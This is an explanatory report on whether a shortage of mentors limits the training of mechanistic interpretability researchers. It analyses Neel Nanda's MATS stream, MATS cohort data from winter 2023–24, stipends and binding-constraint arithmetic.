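# Mentor shortages in training interpretability researchers

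## Why interpretability trainees need mentors, and what a shortage would look like

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network does its task well, but they don't write the computations themselves and cannot explain how the resulting system works. Researchers can read the parameters and the activations (the intermediate values the network calculates for each input), but they do not know what these numbers mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical standard by which researchers understand how a network reaches its decisions if knowing the mechanism lets them predict what the network will do, or control or improve it.

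A simple research question is where a language model stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. In July 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained to the podcast host Robert Wiblin how to look for it with a technique called activation patching. The researcher asks the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then which sport Babe Ruth plays, and saves the activations. She then repeats the Babe Ruth question, but overwrites the activations in one part of the network with those from the Jordan run. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that part probably carries the fact. Otherwise, she tries another part.

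Many newcomers learn such work as apprentices, on a project that an experienced researcher (a mentor) supervises. The field is young and has few people who can supervise. It is an open question whether mentors' time, rather than money or computing power, has limited how fast the field could grow.

### How small the field was, and is

In November 2022, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* listed five organisations with people working on the subject: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Academics and independent researchers also worked on it, and Conjecture thought the number of independents was growing fast but hard to measure. In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people".

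*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount from the same year, gives a figure of the same order of magnitude. It lists ten organisations under interpretability, with a total of 122 full-time equivalent staff. Only three of the ten (Anthropic and the research groups of Max Tegmark and David Bau) date from 2022 or earlier. The total could be too high or too low. Each organisation gets a single category, so the total includes all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers and none of Google DeepMind's 30, although Nanda's team works there. The analyst guessed the staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and one commenter, extrapolating from earlier upward revisions, suspected that the whole dataset was 50 to 100 per cent too low.

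The number of people in the field also depends on how "mechanistic interpretability" is defined. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, but *Mechanistic?* (2024) finds that many recent papers apply the term to any inspection of a model's internals. The count is higher under the broader definition, even if no one new has entered the field.

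Still, if a field grows from a handful of people to a couple of hundred in about five years, most of its members are recent arrivals, and the possible mentors come mainly from the small group who were there before them. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, a figure that gives a rough sense of scale but is not a count of potential mentors. However, newcomers to such a field may not take long to become experienced. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that interpretability was tiny when he entered it, and that in a fast-growing area a person can become one of the most experienced people very quickly.

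### What a supervisor adds

Nanda, who had mentored about 50 junior researchers by 2025, gives the most detailed account of what a supervisor contributes. He starts with strategic decisions about which problem to take on, which of several promising directions to pursue first, and when to abandon a dead end. In 2025 he thought that enough papers had already shown which parts of a network perform some task, and that a new one would have to use such a finding to reveal something deeper about the model. A newcomer who had read the older papers might not realize this and think the basketball question was a good project. Nanda's guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) warns that the field has fads, which are popular for a year or so and then run into their limits, and that people who catch up through the literature may not notice that other researchers have moved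 on.

A supervisor also helps with experimental design, which includes thinking of other explanations for a result. Nanda gave Wiblin an example. Researchers in David Bau's group altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when asked how to reach the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. They seemed to have edited the stored fact. Later work suggested that the alteration had instead added a new and very strong association on top of the old one. After a prompt that mentioned the tower in passing, the altered model would even give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. Nanda thinks well of the original paper, but uses it to show that several explanations often fit the same result and that it is easy to be overconfident in one of them. A supervisor who has seen this happen ten times will think of a test like the Obama prompt sooner than a second-year student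 will.

Supervisors also help in more ordinary ways. They know the field and can point a trainee to a relevant paper or technique before the trainee reinvents it. Some trainees also benefit from what Nanda calls a light-touch manager, who confirms that they are on a sensible path, expects to hear about their progress and clarifies what to do next.

Much of the need for mentors concerns research taste, meaning judgement about which problems to choose, which experiments to run and when to change direction. Nanda's central claim is that taste is slow to gain, because feedback on it is slow, but quick to use. A trainee who writes faulty code finds out within minutes or hours. She learns whether she was right to persist with a line of work after weeks, and it may take months to learn whether the research idea was any good. In a three-month project, she might therefore get feedback on her choice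 of problem only once, and that feedback would be noisy, since good ideas also fail because of poor execution or bad luck.

A mentor shortens this loop. Nanda likens the mentor's answers to labelled training data. Before each meeting, the trainee writes down what she expects the mentor to say, then compares her predictions with the actual answers and asks about every surprise. If she brings, say, five decisions to each of twelve weekly meetings, she gets 60 comparisons in the time her own project takes to produce one result. The mentor can also often tell in a few minutes that an experiment will be inconclusive, which saves the trainee two weeks of work. Nanda writes that when he began supervising, he was surprised at how much difference a weekly check-in made.

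There is reason to discount this testimony somewhat, since it comes from a mentor who recruits for his own programme and offers no comparison with similar people who worked alone. He also qualifies the claim. Nanda's guide calls mechanistic interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own", because teaching materials are plentiful, compute needs are modest and many experiments run fast. It tells beginners to set taste aside at first and practise skills that give quick feedback. It adds that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste, which their trainees would then pick up.

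The case for mentors is strongest when a trainee can already run experiments and has to decide which ones are worth running. Some of a supervisor's tasks don't require an interpretability researcher. Someone with no record in the field can ask about progress and keep a project on schedule, and language models can now do a fair part of a literature search. Judgement about problems and evidence is harder to get elsewhere, so if there is a shortage, it is probably of people who can offer that judgement.

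### MATS

Much of the evidence on mentoring comes from MATS, a fellowship originally called ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, which places new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months. Participants are called scholars, and a stream consists of a mentor or team of mentors and the scholars they selected. In the main part of the programme, the research phase, scholars carry out a supervised project. Some stay on for an extension to finish a paper or start another. Nanda's stream begins with an online trial period, the exploration phase, and a minority of those who enter it continue to the research phase. MATS covers many areas of AI safety besides interpretability, and most of its published figures combine all of them.

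### Which input binds

A field is short of mentors when they are its binding constraint, meaning that a few more mentors would raise output even if the other inputs stayed fixed. Mentors can be busy without this being true.

Suppose that a programme has 10 mentors who offer three places each, which makes 30. Its money covers 20 places, and 100 applicants are qualified. Each scholar needs a mentor, a funded place and the ability to do the work, so the cohort can be no larger than the smallest of the three numbers:

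cohort = min(30, 20, 100) = 20

Funding limits the cohort here. An eleventh mentor would raise mentor capacity to 33 scholars but leave the cohort at 20, whereas funding one more scholar would raise it to 21. If a donor increased the budget to 50 places and nothing else changed, the cohort would be min(30, 50, 100) = 30, and mentor time would become the limit. Another mentor would then add three scholars, and more stipends would add none. The programme could truthfully say in both cases that it was turning good people away, even though only the second involves a shortage of mentors.

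The table sets these two cases beside another, in which the budget is back at 20 places but only 15 applicants are qualified.

| Mentors' places / funded places / qualified applicants | Cohort | Mentors' places unfilled | Qualified applicants refused | Scholars added by one more funded place | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 / 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 1 | Money |
| 30 / 50 / 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 | Mentor time |
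| 30 / 20 / 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Qualified applicants |

From this follow three tests for a real programme:

- Did mentors offer places that went unfilled?
- Did the programme refuse qualified applicants?
- Did extra money enlarge the cohort?

If mentor time is short, the answers to the three questions should be no, yes and no. Refusals alone are weak evidence, because programs also turn people away when funding is the limit. More money can also fail to enlarge a cohort because there is nobody left to admit. People who infer a lack of mentors from long queues of applicants are relying only on the second question.

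The answers will rarely be this clear in real programmes. Unfilled places are easy to miss because a programme that expects a tight budget may decline some mentors before applications open, and their places then appear in no record. The first test therefore has to include willing mentors whom the programme did not take. A fellowship could also have spare places overall and still be short of interpretability mentors, since ten empty places with mentors in AI governance don't help someone who wants to study activations.

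Selectors know how many places they have when they judge who is qualified. With 30 places and 100 plausible applicants, they will tend to raise their standards, and may afterwards describe the other 70 as not quite ready. A standard that the programme set before it saw the numbers, or the later careers of the people it rejected, would be better evidence of who was qualified.

The money test can also mislead. In the middle row of the table, the donor's surplus would pay for 20 stipends, but mentors have no time to supervise the extra scholars. Suppose the programme instead spends the surplus on staff who take over the routine part of supervision, and each mentor then accepts four scholars rather than three. The cohort grows from 30 to 40 even though mentor time was the binding constraint, because the money freed some of that time. Interpreting the test therefore requires knowing what the money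 bought. A larger stipend budget tests whether stipends limit the cohort, while paying mentors or supporting staff tests whether money can increase supervision, which is probably more useful for a funder to know.

The example also assumes three scholars per mentor, but a mentor can choose to take six and give each of them half the time. The scholar-to-mentor ratio (the number of scholars in a cohort divided by the number of mentors) is therefore a weak guide to how much supervision each scholar receives. Two programmes with the same ratio may differ several-fold in hours of supervision per scholar.

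### Two meanings of growth

That choice matters because people use "growth" to mean either more training places or more researchers who can work without supervision. Working without supervision means choosing their own problems and noticing when a result does not hold up.

They can come apart. Let the 10 mentors train 30 scholars, half of whom become independent researchers: that makes 15. Now the mentors take 60 scholars in the same total hours, and because each gets less attention only a quarter reach independence. That also makes 15. The programme has doubled and the supply of independent researchers hasn't moved. (It could go the other way. If the first half-hour of a mentor's week does most of the good, the share might fall only to 40 per cent, and the same hours would produce 24.)

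Only growth in the number of independent researchers relieves a mentor shortage later. If three of the 15 independent researchers become mentors, the next round has 13 mentors instead of 10 and, at three places each, 39 places instead of 30. Graduates who still need someone else to choose their problems add to the demand for supervision at whatever organisation hires them.

The first kind is much easier to measure, since programmes publish their cohort sizes. The second can only be measured through proxies, mainly papers and jobs. A paper from a mentored project is a doubtful proxy for the scholar's judgement, because the mentor may have supplied that judgement. A second paper, on a problem the scholar chose after the mentorship ended, would be better evidence.

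## Neel Nanda's training stream

Nanda's stream is the best-documented case of an interpretability mentor with whom more people want to train than he can supervise. He admits about 32 people to a five-week online trial, sees how they do research, and then supervises about eight of them in pairs. According to his profile on the website of the MATS fellowship, he has worked with about 60 scholars so far.

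### The application

Applicants begin by doing some research. For the winter 2023–24 intake, Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. (The wording is from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues at MATS.) By August 2025 the task had grown to about 12 hours, with a maximum of 20, plus up to two hours for an executive summary. Applicants choose the problem and can study for as long as they like before they start counting their hours. They may use language models for any part of the work, and Nanda recommends it because he wants to know how well people do research with the tools they would actually have.

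Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis about a model, collects evidence for and against it, and explains clearly what she found. By that standard, someone who located the basketball fact and stopped there would do worse than someone who also looked for another explanation of the result.

Nanda therefore judges a sample of the person's work, which he gives more weight than credentials. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had minimal interpretability experience when they started. His four most recent cohorts at that point had 33 people, including nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. He admits the assessment is still "super noisy".

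Ordinary application data are also noisy. In an unsigned analysis of selection across the whole fellowship, MATS (2026) found that application features explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variance in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. This is a reason to want more evidence than a CV, but it doesn't show that a 12-hour task predicts those ratings better.

The same analysis includes a small comparison of Nanda's choices with a more conventional screen. For summer 2026, MATS used language models to score applicants centrally on research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Of the 23 Nanda trainees who were also in this central process, 14 did not pass. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that eight of these 14 still appeared on a mentor's ranked list, the last step before offers. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline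 work?*, they got there mostly through Nanda's own process, so he was choosing people whom the central score would have turned away. It is too early to say whether Nanda or the central screen judged them better, because MATS had no ratings of their work in the programme when it ran the analysis. MATS also warns against reading much into so small a group.

The task takes the applicant 12 to 22 unpaid hours, plus any preparation. This is not obviously worse than applying to other mentors. One person who applied to other MATS mentors for summer 2024 tracked 31 hours, after an unusual number of interviews, and described the process in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. Nanda holds no interviews, as he explained in a comment in the same post. The write-up may also help the applicant with other streams, because MATS lets every mentor see it. However, MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due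 August 29* adds that mentors mainly judge applications to their own stream.

The time Nanda spends on selection is not public. If he spent ten minutes on each write-up, a hundred applications would take him about 17 hours.

Neither Nanda nor MATS appears to have published how many people apply to his stream. MATS as a whole had 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 and about 2,200 for summer 2026, but neither total can be split by mentor. For the earlier intake, Rocket and colleagues report that mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of their applicants. If Nanda's stream fell within that range, the ten scholars he finally took came from between 30 and 385 applicants. The true number must be above 30 unless he let every applicant into the trial.

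### Five weeks online

The trial consists of three weeks of part-time preparation and a two-week, full-time research sprint. MATS first called the trial the training phase and now calls it the exploration phase.

In the preparation weeks of 2023, trainees watched Nanda do research live, listened to his lectures on core techniques and brainstormed open problems with him. These sessions take about the same amount of a mentor's time whether three people attend or 30, but advising people on their own projects takes more time as the group grows. In 2025, Nanda warned applicants to expect unstructured, self-driven learning because "there's one of me and 30+ of you".

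Trainees do much of the rest of the teaching themselves. The 2023 intake held reading groups on four well-known interpretability papers, and discussion groups on questions such as whether the field is useful at all. A trainee who has misunderstood a paper may not notice when reading alone, but she probably will when she explains it to someone who understood it differently. Trainees also did a lot of pair programming, in which two people work on the same code and each sees how the other tracks down a bug. In 2025 Nanda suggested that trainees do mini-projects together, each lasting several days. These give a newcomer several chances within three weeks to pick a question, choose an experiment and find out whether the experiment was a sensible choice. They also let her try out possible partners for the sprint.

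The mix of backgrounds should help trainees teach each other, since a former software engineer and a neuroscience postdoc know different things. Nobody seems to have measured how much trainees learn from each other compared with what they learn in Nanda's sessions. Newcomers can correct each other's code and algebra, but they probably can't help each other choose better problems.

Language models can take on some of the same work. Nanda told Wiblin that they are quite bad at expert-level performance but pretty good at the level of a junior colleague. He advised having a model set exercises on a paper and mark the answers, because readers can't easily tell from a summary whether they have understood anything.

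For the sprint, trainees form pairs and spend two weeks on a research project. Nanda bases his decision about who continues largely on the result. Two people working full time for two weeks put in about 160 hours, against 12 for the application task, so he can see things that a short exercise hides: whether they give up on a failing idea in time, whether they check a result that pleases them, and whether they can work with someone else. The drawback is that the result belongs to both partners. He can't easily tell who had the good idea, and a strong trainee with an ill-matched partner may lose her place. (This is an inference from the format; Nanda does not discuss it.)

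Pairs can also begin work on their later paper during the sprint. In winter 2023–24, the pairs who advanced to the research phase continued their sprint projects. But at least one pair in the 2025–26 intake published a sprint report, dropped the test environments they had built, and continued in the same broad area with Nanda and a second adviser.

Trainees in winter 2023–24 who received a stipend got $4,800 for the five weeks. At the $30 an hour that MATS used that winter, this corresponds to 160 hours, or four full-time weeks. With 32 trainees, Nanda has 16 sprint projects to assess, in addition to the talks and discussions.

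### How many continue

When applications opened for winter 2023–24, MATS (2023) reported that 19 people had completed the previous trial and nine had continued. Nanda then accepted 30 trainees, and ten went on to the research phase. For 2025–26 he planned to admit about 32 and keep about eight. The most recent intake with public numbers seems to be summer 2026, which Ha (2025) announced on behalf of MATS in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* It had the same targets, with the trial running from 2 February to 6 March 2026 and the research phase from 1 June to 21 August.

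| Intake | Exploration phase | Research phase | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 19 (completed) | 9 | 47% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 30 (accepted), plus 14 auditors | 10 | 33% |
| Winter 2025–26 | about 32 (planned) | about 8 (planned) | 25% |
| Summer 2026 | about 32 (planned) | about 8 (planned) | 25% |

The trial has grown by roughly two thirds since summer 2023, but Nanda still takes eight to ten people through to a paper. A trainee's chances of getting that far have fallen from about one in two to one in four.

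Rocket and colleagues say that 15 people took part in the winter 2023–24 trial without a stipend because of funding constraints. By 2025 every phase was paid. If a lack of stipends had been limiting the size of Nanda's research phase, it should have grown once they were available, but it shrank from ten scholars to about eight. A limit on his time would explain this. Other explanations are possible, since MATS has had a say in how many places each mentor gets, and Nanda may think that a group of eight does better work.

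The participant counts for winter 2023–24 differ by five. Rocket and colleagues give 30 trainees who could progress and, in a footnote, 14 auditors who took part knowing that they could not, which makes 44. They also write that 24 of Nanda's trainees received a stipend and 15 others did not, which makes 39. If all the auditors were unpaid, the 39 include only 25 of the 30 trainees. The other five may have dropped out early or declined the stipend, but the retrospective doesn't explain the difference. If only 25 trainees finished the trial, 40 per cent of those who finished went on, and the fall from summer 2023, where the 19 trainees counted all completed it, is less steep than it appears in the table.

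### Six hours a week

In the research phase, each pair works for 12 weeks on a paper, in person, and has a check-in with Nanda of 1.5 hours a week. With four pairs, the arithmetic is:

4 pairs × 1.5 hours = 6 hours of meetings a week

6 hours ÷ 8 scholars = 0.75 hours per scholar

Over 12 weeks this takes 72 hours of Nanda's time, or nine per scholar. Each scholar attends the whole of her pair's meeting, so she gets 18 hours with him. If he gave every scholar a separate project and a meeting of the same length, he would need 12 hours a week instead of six.

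Pairing also lets scholars talk through a puzzling result on the day they get it. By the end of the week they have probably settled the easy questions and can use their meeting with Nanda for the ones they disagree on. The drawback is that eight scholars produce four projects instead of eight. Each scholar also shares the decisions about what to work on and when to stop, which she came to practise making.

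The figure of 0.75 hours excludes Nanda's support on Slack, the paper drafts he presumably reads, and the work of selecting scholars before the check-ins begin. Suppose he reads 100 applications at ten minutes each (17 hours), spends an hour on each of 16 sprint projects (16 hours), and spends five hours on the drafts of each of four papers (20 hours). These numbers are guesses and don't come from Nanda. Together they add 53 hours to the 72 hours of meetings, for a total of 125 hours per intake, or nearly 16 per scholar. The weekly meetings would then be somewhat more than half of the work, not counting Slack or the sessions he runs during the trial.

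The phases also overlap. The research phase for the winter intake ran from 5 January to 27 March 2026, and the trial for the summer intake began on 2 February. For five weeks, Nanda had four pairs writing papers and about 32 newcomers in the trial, while also running a team at Google DeepMind. But a second adviser worked on some of the 2025–26 projects, and someone other than Nanda advised at least one project from the exploration phase.

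Nanda's scholars get little of his time, but he reports that most of them publish. His claims vary slightly within his 2025 call for applicants. In one place the "typical" scholar publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference, in another "all recent scholars" have done so, and in a footnote it is "almost all", with many of the papers too new to have finished peer review. Even the cautious version is a high rate for a group that included many newcomers to the field. However, the scholars had passed two rounds of selection, so some of them would have written good papers under any supervisor or without one.

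Past scholars have told Nanda that he is good at finding weaknesses in their work and generating ideas, but that he expects them to work independently and can be blunt. The format is probably a worse fit for a trainee who needs daily help. But more hours with another supervisor would not necessarily be better. Nanda told Wiblin that supervising is a very different skill from research, and the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy for their students.

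### The extension

Scholars in the stream often take an extension of three to 12 months. A second paper would be better evidence of their own judgement than the first, but Nanda does not say how many of them publish one.

The available figures cover all of MATS. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 36 scholars did a four-month extension, and 75 per cent of them published results in some form, including papers, forum posts and code, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. In its call for winter 2027, MATS offers extensions of six to 12 months. More than 80 per cent of scholars who apply for one get it, so most of the selection happens before this stage.

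Scholars in an extension see their mentor less often than before, but they overlap with later intakes. Someone who finished the research phase in March 2026 and stayed for six months would still have been there in September, after the summer research phase had ended. A count of eight scholars per intake therefore understates how many people Nanda advises at any one time.

### Trainees who did not continue

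Most trainees do not get past the exploration phase to the research phase, but Nanda says he designed it to be worth their while anyway. The best evidence for this is from summer 2025, when five trainees who did not continue with him found other mentors in the same MATS cohort as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects.

Nanda doesn't say how many people this was out of. If the trial was about as large as the next one, which had 32 trainees and eight places, about 24 people did not continue. The two groups may overlap, so between eight and 15 of the 24 got a mentor or help with a paper, and between nine and 16 got neither.

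Nanda's stream was turning away qualified people, at least by other mentors' standards. Five of the people he rejected were good enough for another MATS mentor, who had their own standards and no reason to do him a favour. The papers also show that his capacity is not entirely fixed. Including the eight to ten trainees from the trial, he was helping 16 to 18 people write papers in that round, about twice the size of his official group. The additional trainees presumably got much less of his time than the scholars with a weekly meeting.

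Nanda reports that the median participant rates the trial as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, though this median may include people who were selected. Jay Bailey, a trainee in winter 2022–23 who was not selected, told MATS that the process helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability in the long term. He also called the stream demanding and said it was not an environment for everyone. MATS chose which testimonials to print, so his caveat is more informative than his praise.

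Rocket and colleagues cite the 14 auditors, who joined without any prospect of a place, as further evidence that the trial is worth doing for its own sake. This is a reasonable argument for the preparation weeks, but a weaker one for the sprint. Auditors were free to complete the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none did. Two weeks of full-time work may not be attractive when there is no place to win and probably no stipend.

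Nanda also lists drawbacks. The trial is competitive, and some people find knowing their chances very stressful. He thinks, though, that participants are generally kind to one another, partly because everyone needs a partner for the sprint. People with full-time jobs struggle to find the time. Most events take place between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in East Asia.

The uncertainty used to be worse. Before one of the earlier intakes, a prospective applicant had heard that trainees learned whether they could continue only near the end of the trial, too late to arrange anything else for the summer. In winter 2023–24, the trial ended on 22 December and the research phase began in Berkeley on 8 January, which left trainees 17 days to give notice at a job or find another plan. The 2025–26 intake had two months between the decision and the start, and the summer 2026 intake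 had about 11 weeks. In the summer 2026 intake, 23 trainees also had an application in MATS's central process to fall back on. Trainees who fail keep the stipend for the trial and can try again, which MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages.

The trial looks worthwhile for someone who can spare five weeks, since it is paid and offers perhaps a one-in-three to three-in-five chance of a mentor or a paper even after rejection. The case is weaker for people rejected at the application stage, who are probably the largest group. They do at least a day and a half of unpaid work and get neither the stipend nor the company of other trainees. Some unsuccessful applicants have told Nanda that they enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a career in research, but those who felt they had wasted a weekend had less reason to write to him.

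## The MATS cohort of winter 2023–24

The ten scholars whom Nanda kept after his trial in December 2023 joined a MATS cohort of 63. About 15 per cent of the 429 applicants got in. Five scholars took part entirely online, and the rest spent at least part of the ten-week research phase in Berkeley. The cohort is a good test of the idea that mentors are scarce, because Rocket and colleagues give two explanations for its size. They call mentor time the limiting constraint on MATS, but also write that MATS lacked the money to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted.

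The cohort has two reported mentor counts. The summary gives 20 mentors, but the list of names has 23, of whom seven were returning and 16 were new. The difference may come from how teams were counted. The Alignment Research Group at New York University mentored as a team, and counting a team of four as one mentor would reduce the count from 23 to 20. This is a guess, and MATS's own page for the cohort doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since it combines the total of 20 with the 16 new mentors from the longer list. There were 3.2 scholars per mentor if the cohort had 20 mentors, and 2.7 if it had 23.

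Interpretability was the largest research area. In the discussion below the report by Rocket and colleagues, the organisers put its share of scholar research at 44 per cent, or about 28 scholars. The share depends on the definition, since 52 per cent of the final talks featured interpretability of some kind and 37 per cent featured mechanistic interpretability. One mentor counted about eight of the 23 mentors as working on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda mentored ten scholars, more than a third of those doing interpretability. The cohort's survey results combine all research areas, so they can't show whether interpretability mentors were busier than the others.

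### Where the claim about mentor time comes from

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which then ran MATS, had already written "our limiting constraint is mentor time" in 2022, when it announced the programme's second round and named six mentors. SERI gave this as the reason for its demanding application, because it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admitting a weak one.

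*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, quoted the sentence and added that MATS was "principally bottlenecked on mentor time", but also reported that MATS had too little money that summer to fill all the places its mentors offered. The winter report, by Rocket and colleagues, quoted the sentence again, but its own text named both scholar funding and mentor time as bottlenecks. The strongest statement of the mentor shortage is therefore a quotation from a much smaller programme, almost two years earlier. The way MATS allocated places in winter 2023–24 is better evidence.

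### How MATS divided the places

MATS chose its mentors first, and each mentor then named the largest number of scholars they were willing to take. MATS did not have enough money to fund all these places, so its executive tried to give each funded place to the mentor with whom one more scholar would be most valuable.

Suppose an experienced mentor offers eight places, and the executive values her scholars, from the first to the eighth, at 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points. A new mentor offers two places, worth 6 and 3 points. If MATS can pay for five scholars, it picks those worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, so the experienced mentor gets four and the new mentor gets one. The points are invented, but the result matches the report's examples: an experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one gets any, while a new mentor's first scholar might come before an experienced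 mentor's eighth.

Five of the ten places remain empty in this example. Money limits the size of the cohort, so a third mentor could not enlarge it but could improve it. The third mentor's first scholar might be worth 8.5 points and replace the new mentor's only scholar, who was worth 6.

Most mentors that winter received fewer places than they had asked for. Some received their maximum, and two went over it. Mentors with full streams were limited by their own time. Rocket and colleagues don't name them. If several of them worked on interpretability, that area could have been short of mentors while the programme as a whole was short of money.

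The maximums may be too high. A mentor who expects to get fewer scholars than she requests might ask for five when she wants three, since she loses nothing by asking. But a comparison with the previous cohort also suggests that money was the limit.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Mentors | 15 | 20 or 23 |
| Scholars in the research phase | 60 | 63 |
| Scholars per mentor | 4.0 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
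| Length of the research phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend per hour | $40 | $30 |

MATS added between five and eight mentors but only three scholars. If mentor time had limited the number of scholars in the summer, adding that many mentors should have raised it by more. Part of the fall in scholars per mentor may have been deliberate, because most of the winter mentors were new and MATS may not have wanted to give a first-time mentor four scholars.

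MATS also turned away people who could probably have done the work. Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who just missed a place as generally quite talented, and report that some applicants with perfect scores on an engineering test by CodeSignal, an outside company, did not get in. The scores did not depend on how many places MATS had, but the test measured general programming ability, not research ability. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, then said in a later survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

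A lack of money can use up mentor time. MATS could afford to give the same test to only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take it. With a larger testing budget, mentors could have skipped reading the applications of those who failed.

A shortage of strong applicants could also limit the number of scholars. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no application met their standards, so more funding or mentor time would not have helped.

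### What another scholar would have cost a mentor

MATS asked the winter mentors what they would have given up to supervise one more scholar. Ninety-five per cent said they would have made less progress on their own projects, and 20 per cent said they would have had less time for their other scholars. If 20 mentors answered, 19 gave the first answer and four gave the second, so at least three gave both.

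Asked separately what they would have done that winter without MATS, 74 per cent of mentors said mentoring had taken time from the same projects they pursued outside the programme. Rocket and colleagues use this figure to justify their high bar for scholars. Some mentors would have supervised people in another programme instead, perhaps the Astra Fellowship, which the Berkeley office Constellation ran at the same time. To that extent, MATS was competing for existing mentor time.

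The 95 per cent figure shows that mentors are busy, but not that there is a shortage of them. Almost anything a good researcher agrees to do takes time from her research, so the figure could be just as high in a programme with twice as many mentors as it needed.

A hypothetical mentor is willing to take four scholars, knowing that each will take three hours a week from her research, but MATS can fund only two. Asked about a third, she truthfully answers that it would slow down her own work. She would still accept the third scholar, because she had already accounted for the lost time when she offered four places, so the missing stipend is the only obstacle. Her time becomes the limit at the fifth scholar, whom she would refuse even if MATS paid.

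Judging roughly by their maximums, most mentors would have taken another scholar if there had been money for one.

The 20 per cent figure is better evidence of scarcity, because these mentors seem to have had a fixed number of hours for supervision, so each additional scholar would have left less time for the rest. The other 80 per cent could apparently have taken the extra hours from other work, mostly their own research. Rocket and colleagues thought that adding scholars to MATS would probably not yet reduce the time each one received. They expected this to change once better funding let more mentors take on as many scholars as they could supervise.

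The time mentors lose from their own research matters to the field even when it doesn't limit the cohort. If the mentor in the example takes two more scholars for ten weeks, she loses 60 hours of research. The scholars' work may make up for some of this, but many fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to first-time mentors, who expected more than ten weeks allowed. So more money would probably have funded a larger cohort, but it's less clear that the field would have gained from filling every place mentors offered.

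### What the stipend cut paid for

Before the winter cohort, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. It had asked former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, and the average was $13.50 an hour. A third would have taken part for nothing, and $30 would have been enough for 85 per cent. These answers probably understate what applicants need, because former scholars already knew that the programme had been worth their time, and anyone who needed more than $40 had never joined.

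Rocket and colleagues estimate that the cut let MATS accept about 18 more scholars. They don't show the calculation, but it is possible to reconstruct one that gives the same number. In its call for applications, MATS offered $12,000 per scholar, which is ten weeks of 40 hours at $30. At the old rate this would have been $16,000. The 24 people with a stipend in Nanda's trial got $4,800 each and would have got $6,400. The total saving was:

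63 × $4,000 + 24 × $1,600 = $290,400

$290,400 ÷ $16,000 per scholar ≈ 18 scholars

The estimate of 18 scholars counts only stipends, but a scholar also needs housing and a desk. On the funding platform Manifund, MATS put the cost of an additional scholar that winter at $22,400. If that figure includes the stipend, it would have been $26,400 at the old stipend rate, and the saving from the stipend cut would have paid for 11 scholars. On either estimate, the cohort would have been at least a sixth smaller without the cut.

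The extra scholars needed supervision as well as stipends, and MATS evidently found mentors for them. If mentor time had been the limit, MATS would have had the saving left over or spent it on something else. Manifund donors paid for another 8.5 scholars, which provided a second test of the same kind. Even after both additions, most mentors had fewer scholars than they had asked for.

The stipend test has weaknesses. Nobody observed what the cohort would have looked like at $40, so the figure of 18 scholars is an estimate based on a fixed budget. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the budget isn't fixed, since a lower cost per scholar might encourage donors to give more. Funders also decide partly based on who the mentors are, so a mentor they admire can bring in money as well as hours. This makes the limits on funding and mentor time harder to separate than in the simple model, where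 the scarcest input limits the cohort.

A lower stipend could also have driven good applicants away. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. There were 7 per cent fewer applicants than in the summer, but many things could explain so small a change. Total pay for the research phase fell only slightly, from $12,800 for eight weeks at $40 an hour in the summer to $12,000 for ten weeks in the winter.

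### How much supervision scholars received

Money seems to have limited the number of scholars, but each scholar may still have had too little of a mentor's time. Scholars estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them. The mean was higher, at 3.0 hours, because some mentors gave much more time than most. Over ten weeks, the median scholar would have had about 20 hours.

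If every hour had been one-to-one, the mean would imply 63 × 3 = 189 hours of mentoring a week, or between eight and nine and a half per mentor. The actual total was lower, because two scholars in the same meeting would each report the full hour. The New York University team, for example, promised a one-hour weekly meeting per project, occasional individual meetings, detailed comments on drafts and Slack replies, typically within 48 hours.

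Scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 per cent considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. Half of the others chose their peers. Of the 61 scholars who answered, about 23 chose mentorship and about 19 chose their peers, if "the others" include the 15 who did not name a most valuable part.

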